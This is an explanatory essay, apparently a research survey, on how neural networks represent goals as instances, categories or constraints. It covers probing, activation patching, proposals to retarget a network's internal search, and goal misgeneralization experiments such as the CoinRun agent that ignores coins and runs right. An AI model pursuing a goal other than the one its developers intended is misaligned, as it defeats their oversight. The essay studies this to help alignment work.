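# At What Level of Abstraction Do Neural Networks Represent Their Targets?

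## What it means to represent a target as a category, a constraint or an instance

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Many trained networks work towards some outcome. An agent in a maze game heads for the exit. A language model writing a couplet has to end the second line on a word that rhymes, and the same model, after seeing a few English words paired with their French equivalents, will translate the next one. Here, a *target* is whatever outcome a network's computation is working towards.

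An observer can usually see which outcome a network reaches, but it is much harder to tell how general the representation guiding it is. Suppose engineers train an agent to fetch a red cup that always stands on the left shelf, and the agent learns to do this flawlessly. Something inside it now relates to the cup, but it might represent this particular cup, a spot on the shelf, red cups in general, or a condition such as "red and able to hold water". Each of these would produce the same training results, so distinguishing them requires rearranging the room or changing something inside the network.

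### Which outcomes a target accepts

The sentence "Richard III seeks a horse", an example from the encyclopedia entry *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, is ambiguous. It normally means that any of a range of horses would end his search, but it can also mean that he is looking for one particular horse and no other will do. The two readings differ in what would count as success, and we can ask what would count as success for a network too. Let $A$ be the set of possible outcomes that would satisfy the network's target.

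- For an *instance target*, $A$ has a single member: one particular object, place or word.
- For a *category target*, $A$ contains all the members of a kind, such as red cups, and any of them will do.
- For a *constraint target*, $A$ contains whatever passes a condition, such as being red and holding water. The condition leaves open which of the passing candidates the network ends up with.

The words "could come about" are needed because a target that accepts only one object in a given room may still not be an instance target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, Sally believes, on purely general grounds, that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever it is must be happy. That person happens to be Bill. Brenda, who has watched Bill enjoying himself there from her hotel room, also believes he is happy. Bill makes both beliefs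 true, but only Brenda's is plausibly about him. A network's target can be like Sally's belief. "Whatever red cup is in the room" may pick out exactly one cup in every training run, but it is not an instance target, because a different red cup would have satisfied it equally well.

Conditions can also combine. If one accepts $A_1$ and another accepts $A_2$, the two together accept the overlap, $A_1 \cap A_2$. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this as a basic property of goals. Somebody who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury, for example, still goes on practice runs, but lengthens them gradually. They warn that goals have to be combined before planning. Suppose a rat wants to collect three cheeses, and knows one good route to the big cheese by way of a small blue one and another by way of a small pink one. If it plans by averaging the two routes,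 it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

Every category is logically also a constraint, since being a red cup is itself a condition, and so is every instance, with the condition "identical to this cup". We therefore can't tell the three apart from the set $A$ alone. They differ in what the network stores. With a category target, the network holds a representation of the kind and starts from it. With a constraint target, some part of the computation checks each candidate against a condition. This fits well with Abel and Ho's distinction between the form of a goal and its meaning. In their example, the resolution to eat out less is close in meaning to the resolution to cook at home more. They suggest the second may be easier to plan from, since it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of the many places to avoid.

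The level of abstraction matters for *retargeting*, the proposal to redirect a network by editing its internals while leaving its abilities intact, because the editor has to know whether to insert a place, a kind or a condition. It also matters for *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something its trainers did not intend, because the level determines what the agent will substitute when the familiar object is missing. Editing an objective precisely also requires knowing the level, since changing a stored kind affects every member of that kind, including those the editor never considered.

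### Looking inside a network

A network consists of units arranged in *layers*. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function $g$, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. In the notation of Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, the output of unit $n$ in layer $l$ is

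$$a_n^l = g\Big(\sum_m w_{nm}^l \, a_m^{l-1}\Big).$$

Training sets the multipliers $w$, called the *weights*, which then stay fixed. The network computes the outputs $a$, called the *activations*, afresh for each input. In the cup agent, the weights hold whatever the agent learned about fetching during training, while the activations at a given step reflect the room in front of the camera. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, each layer also adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, from which later layers read.

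A *feature* is a unit, or more often a direction in the space of activations, that responds to one recognizable property, such as redness. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says researchers look at directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The survey's definition of a feature also requires that changing the feature changes the associated behaviour.

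To find out whether a layer carries some piece of information, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about whether the input is English or French. The researcher feeds the layer's activations to a probe, compares its guesses with the right answers and adjusts it after each error. If the information is absent, the error stays high. A flexible enough probe can also learn patterns of its own, so careful researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and check how much better the first one does.

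A good probe score shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, draws finer distinctions. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that later stages could read, and later stages may in fact use it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The retina's output, for example, contains enough information to identify an object, but in a form that needs a lot more processing. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze wall in a readable format even though the texture has no bearing on finding food.

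*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy case in which what can be decoded from a model differs from what it outputs. The model answers 0 or 1, whichever has the higher score. The score for 0 is always 0. The score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0, and −1 when the right answer is 1. The model therefore answers 0 every time, even though the right answer can always be read from the score for 1.

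To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one input, record some activations, and paste them into a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues define the effect as the change in a chosen measure of the output, such as the score for the expected answer. If pasting activations from a left-shelf run into a right-shelf run makes the cup agent reach left, those activations help determine where it reaches. *Steering* adds a vector to the activations. A common method takes the average activations on prompts that a language model refuses, subtracts the average on prompts where it complies, and adds some multiple of the difference to push the model towards refusing.

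Neither removing information from a network nor steering the network is a conclusive test. If removal has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If steering works, it may do so through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Still, a successful intervention provides evidence about causes, which a probe alone can't.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that a target can be easy to read from a model's activations at a place where changing those activations doesn't affect the model's behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, walk through a grid to a goal square, and trained probes on its activations to recover the map. The probes' best guess for the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on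 the largest grids. The researchers then patched in activations from runs with the goal or the agent moved. Patching a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's choice of action changed only when they patched all the layers at once, either at the part of the prompt that described the grid or right before the answer. They call these patching experiments preliminary.

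A probe's success can also leave unclear whether a network represents a category or only its instances. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that accurately predicts a word's grammatical category from a model's activations. This doesn't establish that the model encodes grammatical category, because the probe may only be identifying individual words and matching each to a category it was paired with in training. Similarly, if a probe for "cup" has only been given activations from one cup, its success is no evidence that the network represents cups in general. Training the probe on some cups and testing it on others would be a first step toward such evidence.

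### The red cup under three tests

Suppose the original cup on the agent's shelf has a chip in its handle, large enough for the camera to detect. Without such a mark, the agent could not tell this cup from its twin, so an instance target for the object would be impossible. The table gives the expected behaviour of four pure versions of the agent when an experimenter replaces or moves the original cup.

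| What the agent's target is | Another red cup on the left shelf | A red bowl on the left shelf | The old cup on the right shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| This cup (instance) | leaves it | leaves it | goes right |
| This spot (instance) | takes it | takes it | goes left, finds nothing |
| Red cups (category) | takes it | leaves it | goes right |
| Red and holds water (constraint) | takes it | takes it | goes right |

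In training, with the old cup on the left shelf, all four rows would have the same outcome, so the reward did not favor any row over the others.

Substituting another cup tests whether the target is that particular cup or something wider. Substituting a bowl can also show whether the target is red cups or red things that hold water, which a second red cup can't. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran an actual experiment of this kind, giving agents that had learned to reach one coloured shape pairs of other coloured shapes.

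Moving the cup separates the object from the place, but an agent that keeps going to the empty left shelf may have the shelf as its target, or it may have no target, only a habit of turning left. Psychologists have the same problem with rats. Abel and Ho describe the standard approach, which is to move the water to a new place in the maze and see whether the animal stops going to the old one. If it does, that counts as evidence of a goal. To test the agent that keeps going to the shelf, one could put a box in its way. An agent with the shelf as its target should go around the box, whereas an agent repeating a fixed sequence of movements would run into it. Arghal and colleagues did something similar to moving the cup when they mirrored and rotated their grids, and they found no statistically significant change in how well the model navigated. This suggests that the model wasn't tied to particular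 layouts, but because their prompt showed the goal's position every time, it is little evidence of what an agent learns when the goal never moves in training.

Neither of these tests can distinguish a category from a constraint that accepts the same things, because an agent that checks candidates for "red" and "cup-shaped" would fill in the third row as the category agent does. *Editing the internal state* can distinguish them, at least in principle. Suppose a researcher has found the activations that carry the target. If they encode a position, overwriting it with the right shelf's position should send the agent there, even if the shelf is empty. If they encode a kind, replacing "cup" with "bowl" should make the agent fetch bowls wherever they are, including in rooms not tried during the edit. If they encode a pair of conditions, the researcher should be able to make the agent accept blue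 cups as well as red ones by deleting only "red", which would not be possible if the kind were stored as a single unit.

These predictions apply to clean cases. An edit might fail only because the researcher picked the wrong layer, and a real network may well represent its target as something in between, such as a category with a few conditions attached.

### Different levels at different moments

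A network can change the level at which it represents its target during a task. The cup agent might start with a constraint, that the object must be red and able to hold water, and check everything in view against it. If three objects meet the constraint, the agent might choose one, and its activations would from then on encode that object's position, because the arm needs a position to reach for. Researchers would then be right to report a constraint if they probed the early steps and an instance if they probed the late ones.

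A similar shift in content appears in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments. Probes recovered the contents of the grid's squares with about 75 per cent accuracy before the model reasoned about its move, and about 60 per cent afterwards. Accuracy for the model's next action rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning moves the emphasis from the layout of the grid to the immediate choice. The same probe, on the same model and task, can therefore give a different result a few hundred words later, although the change here is not from constraint to instance.

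Layers differ as well. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual rule of thumb that the middle layers are richest in information because they sit between those that process the input and those that produce the output. Many researchers try every layer. So to say how a network represents its target, we have to specify a layer and a moment, and we have to do the same when we edit that representation. For example, deleting "red" from the cup agent's condition after it has chosen a cup would be too late to change what it brings back.

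## Theory: what redirecting an internal search assumes about its target

The best-known plan for editing a network's target comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Many proposals for it combine a complicated training scheme with an assumption that researchers will have good tools for reading networks. Wentworth argued that if the tools were good enough, researchers could skip the scheme and set the target directly. He called this "Just Retarget the Search", and it has three steps:

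1. Find the network's own concept for whatever it ought to pursue. Wentworth's candidates include human values, the user's intention, and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction.
2. Find the process inside the network that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process, or overwrite its input, so that it searches for plans that achieve the chosen concept.

For the cup agent, this would mean finding its representation of "bowl", finding whatever works out how to reach things, and connecting the two.

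If the plan worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, in which training gives the network a goal other than the one developers rewarded. Developers would still have to pick a good target. Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligent system, because a slight error in aim could be fatal. He also expected that developers would have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search was only partly formed, so that a badly aimed system never had the chance to interfere.

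### Two assumptions and a slot

Wentworth's plan assumes that the network has a suitable concept to point the search at. He bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a few summary quantities, and noise wipes out the rest, so different learners should tend to arrive at the same concepts.

The plan also assumes that training produces a search process that can take different goals. Here Wentworth relies on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term *mesa-optimization* for when a trained network is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They expect training to favour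 such systems because search is compact. For example, a program that looks ahead in chess can be much shorter than a book of memorized openings.

Even if both assumptions hold, the last step can fail, because the place where the search reads its target may not accept the kind of thing found in the first step. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that hand-written algorithms have a known format for their targets. Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, takes a function that scores positions, and the route-finding algorithm A* takes a coordinate. A* could not use "what the user intends" as a target, because that concept is not a coordinate. The two writers said nobody knew what format a target would have in a search learned by a network.

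So the plan needs a target slot that accepts abstract concepts. A retargetable search isn't enough, because a network whose slot accepts only positions can be retargeted only to other positions.

### Search by constraints and subproblems

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, a follow-up to the proposal, Wentworth (2022) defined a general-purpose search as one that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. This defines search by its input and output, whereas many readers of the proposal had taken it to mean generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. People can evidently do something like general-purpose search. Within a couple of years, for example, one of Wentworth's colleagues built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and moderated online debates.

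His example of such a search is planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores, so location hardly restricts the plan and the planner can leave it for later. Free time is scarce, so the planner checks the calendar first. The frozen food has to go home straight away, which favours a slot late in the day. The planner then chooses a store close to the day's last appointment. Each constraint rules out a large share of the possible plans. The planner never compares whole trips, and fills in details such as the exact route later.

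General-purpose search also breaks problems into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can run the same procedure to find routes to Sacramento or San Francisco. Wentworth takes this as a reason to expect retargetable search in trained networks, since a procedure that calls itself on subproblems has to accept new targets. But those targets may all be of one kind, and the plan needs a search that accepts other kinds too. A route-finder that can call itself on Sacramento accepts cities as targets, but it still can't look for "any town with a good hospital". The grocery planner is closer to what Wentworth wants because its subproblems are conditions.

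Some also doubt that training favours search. Commenting on the follow-up, Ivan Vendrov disputed the argument from compactness. He wrote that standard training favours small weights rather than short programs, and that attempts to shrink a model like GPT-3 by more than a factor of about two lost a lot of performance. He still came away thinking A*-like search more likely than before. NicholasKees and janus add that information in a transformer only moves up through the layers during a single pass. A subroutine used at five depths therefore has to be learned five times, which makes a reusable search module harder to learn. A model that writes out its reasoning partly avoids this limit because it can read its own intermediate results.

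There is direct evidence of a learned search in at least one small agent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) reverse-engineers a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network is recurrent, so it can reuse the same weights several times before each move. Some of its activations form grids that match the board, with one or more grids for each direction. A high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in that direction. Small, fixed patterns of weights extend paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which allows another route to replace it.

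Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations for box and agent movement, which changed the agent's move in about 88 per cent of cases. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, after which an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. They found similar structures in four other independently trained networks.

This supports the assumption of learned search for a small, recurrent game-playing network. The target's level of abstraction seems to differ between the weights and the activations. The weights start a backward path from anything that looks like a marked square, so their target is a kind of square, while the activations on a given board hold the positions of particular squares. The researchers didn't try to retarget the network, and they found nothing that looks like a slot where one could write a concept such as "corners".

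### When the goal moves but the estimates stay

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Wentworth's plan was a useful baseline but doubted that the systems that matter would contain a retargetable search. He gave that a low prior because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He added that a network limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is generating those plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may not help much.

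Wentworth replied that search needn't be brute force, and mentioned A*. Shah answered that A* illustrates the problem, because it relies on a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal. If the goal changes, the heuristic has to change too.

Sun, Koenig and Yeoh (2008), in *Generalized Adaptive A\**, give the standard definitions. For each cell $s$ it reaches, the algorithm keeps $g(s)$, the length of the shortest path found so far from the start, and $h(s)$, the estimated distance from there to the goal. It always continues from the cell with the lowest total,

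$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s).$$

Consider an open grid with three rows and seven columns, where each step up, down, left or right costs 1. The search starts in the middle. The goal used to be at the right-hand end of the middle row, and $h$ holds the number of steps to that cell. Somebody now moves the goal to the left-hand end but leaves $h$ as it was. These are the totals $f(s)$ that would guide the search:

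| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 9 (new goal) | 7 | 5 | 3 (start) | 3 | 3 | 3 (old goal) |
| Bottom | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The search goes straight right to the old goal, then fills in the rest of the right-hand side while slowly spreading left. It processes 16 of the 21 cells before it picks the new goal. It would have processed 3 with correct estimates and 11 with no estimates ($h = 0$ everywhere, if ties go to the goal), so the old estimates are worse than none here.

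The search eventually reaches the moved goal by a shortest route, because the old estimates never change by more than one per step. But a network can often run only a limited search. If its layers let it search only ten cells, moving the goal in this way would leave it without a plan.

Wentworth replied that a search can generate its heuristics as it goes. One method is *relaxation*, which means dropping some of the constraints, solving the easier problem and using the answer as a guide. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide a search through the real maze. The same formula works for any start and any goal. He argued more generally that heuristics depend on the environment much more than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should check the calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout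 or a trip to the movies.

Sun and colleagues' algorithm has both kinds of estimate, which makes it a good way to compare the two positions. It has a general formula $H(s, s')$ for the distance between any two cells, as Wentworth would want. It also stores better estimates learned from earlier searches, and those are tied to the old goal. When the goal moves from $s_{goal}$ to $s'_{goal}$, the algorithm corrects them:

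$$h(s) := \max\big(H(s, s'_{goal}),\; h(s) - h(s'_{goal})\big).$$

In the worked example, the general formula estimated that the start was 4 steps from the target. Because of walls, the real distance was 10, which the algorithm learned from its first search. The target then moved by one cell and the corrected estimate was 9, so the algorithm kept nearly all of what it had learned. The correction subtracts the old estimate of the distance from the target's new position to its old one. After a long move, little of the learned knowledge is left, and the search has to fall back on the general formula.

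Whether Shah's objection applies to a network therefore depends on whether the network computes its guidance from the target or has stored guidance for one target. Shah saw no reason for training to produce guidance computed from the target in a system that is a single A*-like search with one fixed goal, since goal-specific shortcuts would make it more efficient. Wentworth instead had in mind a system that calls a search subroutine on many subproblems, where an editor replaces only the goal of the outermost call. Shah agreed that this was plausible and that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to it. But he wasn't sure where the concepts would be located in such a system, and he still expected real systems to be heavily tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role. They also disagreed about whether one could retarget an adult human with full access to the brain. Shah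 expected not, while Wentworth expected basically yes, though the result would be single-minded in a way that normal people aren't.

Another commenter on the proposal considered retargeting Stockfish, a leading chess program, to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has instead of trying to win. The search procedure would still run, but Stockfish's rules for judging who is winning and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter expected such losses to leave a retargeted system unable to compete with one trained for the new goal. Others replied that an AI general enough to be dangerous would have to rely on general methods anyway, or that a retargeted system might be inefficient but still good enough.

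The Sokoban network suggests that the variety of targets in training matters a lot here. Its marked squares changed position from level to level, so stored distances to one square would have been useless, and the network learned to build paths from wherever the squares were. A network whose goal never moved would not have needed to learn this. The result shows only that the network's guidance adapts to new positions, not that the network could plan equally well for a different kind of goal.

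### Goals that lie partly outside the agent

Wentworth and Shah both assumed that any goal a system has is inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute this. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. They also describe an astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star, while an astronomer can tell her that she is flying to Venus. They argue that in both cases the environment partly determines what the goal is.

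The mouse's search could still be redirected, even though its target is yellow things in general, not cheese specifically. Cheese was the only yellow thing around, so it would take something like a lemon in the maze to reveal the difference. An editor who looked for "cheese" inside the mouse would find nothing, but could change the target after finding "yellow".

Goals that only refer to something outside the network are harder to deal with. The post *Trying to isolate objectives* raises the possibility that a network contains only a pointer to its environment, which tells it where to look for what to do. For example, a delivery robot might go to whatever address is on its parcel. Its internals would be the same whether the parcel was for a hospital or a prison. A researcher could read the pointer correctly and still not know the destination, and could redirect the robot by swapping the label,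 without editing its internals. Finding the level of abstraction of such a target would require examining both the pointer and the range of things it might pick out.

The same post describes a network with no separate objective, only a collection of habits that different situations set off. Its author had trained a small agent on one reward and then on another, and subtracted the second round's weight changes from the agent's weights after the first round. If those changes had mostly encoded the new objective, the resulting agent might have avoided the second reward. After some retraining to restore its abilities, it showed no such tendency. The author argues that this result tells us little about whether the agent had an objective, because the changes also altered its policy and reversing weight changes needn't reverse an objective.

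Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because it is hard to tell how specific a goal is. If a goal is a list of propositions $\{p_1, \ldots, p_n\}$, it is hard to distinguish from the same list with $p_{n+1}$ added. For example, does the mouse want cheese, this cheese, or cheese now? Substitutions like those in the cup example can test any single added condition, but the list of possible conditions is endless, so experiments can only settle the level of a target relative to the alternatives tested.

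As further evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that so many different weights can implement the same goal that goals have no recognizable signature. This conclusion seems too strong. They concede that the probe may have caused the failure, and a probe that has to work across hundreds of separately trained networks faces a much harder job than an editor, who needs to understand only one. The networks also had no plans or changing targets, and the probe was given only weights, not activations. The result is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent represents its goal.

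### What each level predicts for retargeting

If a network has an *instance slot*, an editor can redirect the network only to other instances of the same type. An editor could send the cup agent to another shelf but couldn't write in "bowls". This is the kind of edit to look for in the maze-solving network discussed below. An outside program could work around the limit by finding a bowl in each new room and writing in its position, but then the program, not the agent, would represent the category. The edit would also have to come after the network computes the position, or be repeated at every step, because the network might otherwise overwrite it.

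A *category slot* allows the redirection Wentworth had in mind, as long as the right concept exists. The cup agent can't fetch bowls if it has never learned to tell bowls from other things. Good predictions don't guarantee that a usable concept is there. As Wentworth notes in *Alignment By Default*, a detailed physical model of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but we can't tell from the model's accuracy which parts of it are the trees. He also expected that editors would usually have to compose the target from the network's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". Since the network would pursue whatever its concept covers, any difference between its "bowl" and ours would show up in what it brought back.

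In a *constraint system*, an editor has to find every condition that matters. Suppose the cup agent checks for "red" in two places and the editor changes only one of them to "blue". The agent would reject every cup, because no cup is both red and blue all over, and the editor might wrongly conclude that the edit had damaged the agent's abilities. Something similar could happen in the Sokoban network, where the marked squares start the backward paths and also help to stop paths from running past them. An editor who moved only the starting points might leave the old stopping points in place.

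Such conditions may also be hard to find. NicholasKees and janus warn that a search over constraints might never represent a complete candidate solution or refer to its full target, so a researcher looking for either could miss the search. The editor would also have to separate the conditions that make up the goal from those that describe the world. The editor could remove "the cup must be red", but removing "the arm can't pass through the shelf" would make the agent less capable, whatever its target. Researchers found no separate goal in an agent trained on the game Craftax, and an agent like that may have no set of goal conditions to isolate.

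## Behaviour in new environments: which properties of a goal agents pursue

One way to find out what goal an agent has learned is to change something that stayed constant in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of an obstacle course and has to reach a coin. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is a numerical reward, in this case 10 points for touching the coin. The game kept generating new courses, so the agent couldn't memorize a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the course.

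This is goal misgeneralization. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which an agent in a strange environment gets stuck or moves at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new environment.

The training reward was consistent with targets at several levels of abstraction. The agent could have been pursuing coins, which is a category target. It could have been pursuing the far end of the course, which is a kind of place rather than a particular spot, since every course was new. Or it could have been pursuing a coin at the far end, which is a constraint with two conditions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it.

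The moved-coin test is evidence against coins being the agent's target, but it doesn't show whether the agent is aiming for the wall at the right-hand end of the course or just moving right. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Their agent had an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But the actor moved the agent straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned something closer to "go right", which may be only a habit that isn't aimed at any outcome.

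It is hard to say whether the coin influenced the agent at all, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of courses, against 55.50 per cent for a comparison agent that ignored it. The standard agent could have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training courses.

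Shah and colleagues found similar failures in other kinds of systems, including a language model. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. It generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something before answering.

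In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples in a small grid while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, though not as single-mindedly as it could have. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters", so an agent's target may be a matter of degree.

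### A yellow line, a red line and a yellow gem

The coin experiment tested whether an agent pursued an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested which of an object's properties an agent pursued. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

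Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and explained the behaviour differently. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green grid. Such an agent would choose a yellow gem over a red line, because the red line doesn't appear in the green grid.

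If this is right, the apparent preference for colour should change with the colour of the line, and it did. Many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem. On plain black backgrounds, agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, though this relationship explained only 56 per cent of the variation. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes.

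An agent's target may therefore be a property that people wouldn't think to list, such as "bright in the green grid". A result from one agent also may not hold for another trained identically. For example, of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Four possible targets for a red cross

Suppose an agent has learned to reach a red cross, and no other object appeared in its mazes. It might be pursuing red things, crosses, only red crosses, or any object at all. We can give it pairs of new objects and record which object in each pair it reaches first.

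| What the agent is after | Red ring or blue cross | Red cross or blue cross | Red cross or red ring | Blue ring or green diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | red ring | red cross | either | neither |
| Crosses | blue cross | either | red cross | neither |
| Red crosses only | neither | red cross | red cross | neither |
| Any object | either | either | either | either |

Pairing a red ring with a blue cross gives a different result in every row, but the other pairings are still needed. An agent that reaches neither object may be unable to find its way, and giving it a red cross would test for that. An agent that picks the ring and the cross equally often might pursue any object, or it might pursue red objects and crosses equally. Only the agent that pursues any object should also go for the blue ring or the green diamond.

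Brown and Young ran this kind of test on a large scale. Their agents were small image-processing networks with 4.8 million parameters that moved through mazes of 8 × 8 squares. The 12 goals were objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, with one copy for each of the eight red and black objects. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the main analysis. They also trained agents with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298.

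They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been a goal. They ran each pair 100 times. They use "preference" to mean only how often an agent reached one object before the other.

Nothing in training required these preferences to be consistent, so Brown and Young tested whether they were. They gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ with probability

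$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

No set of scores would fit an agent that often took crosses over rings, rings over diamonds, and diamonds over crosses. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

On average, agents generalized more by shape than by colour. Crosses attracted them most. Black attracted them least, probably because the maze walls were also black. But whether an agent favoured shape or colour depended on its goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. These two agents would therefore fall in different rows of the table, even though they had the same training procedure and nearly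 the same goal.

The colours in the two experiments were not comparable, so the overall preference for shape does not necessarily contradict the yellow gem result. Yellow shares a grid with red, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green each had its own grid. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, so, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than any single case.

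Earlier training also affected which properties agents pursued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross was still strongly drawn to blue things and diamonds, although neither property was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a property, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that property and largely blocked it from developing a preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses ended up much less drawn to crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

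### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network with ten adjustable numbers and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list $x$ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. Its value to the agent is

$$v(x) = x \cdot S\mathbf{w},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the ten numbers and the matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent learns each property and how much learning one affects another. The value of an object is therefore the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the goal $g$ is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-v(g)})$. Simulated training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ to increase

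$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The term $p$ favours reaching the goal. The term $h(p)$ is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so it keeps $p$ below 1. The two balance when $v(g) = 1/\tau$. Brown and Young fitted $\tau$ at 0.698, so a fully learned goal has a value of 1.43 and the chance of reaching it is about 81 per cent.

Training on $g$ also changes the value of everything that resembles $g$. If we write $K$ for $SS^T$, their solution implies that the value of any $x$ becomes

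$$v_{new}(x) = v(x) + \Big(\frac{1}{\tau} - v(g)\Big)\frac{x \cdot K g}{g \cdot K g}.$$

The bracket is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The fraction is the similarity between $x$ and the goal, relative to the goal's similarity to itself. Putting Brown and Young's fitted numbers into this equation gives the following values for two agents whose training ended on the same object:

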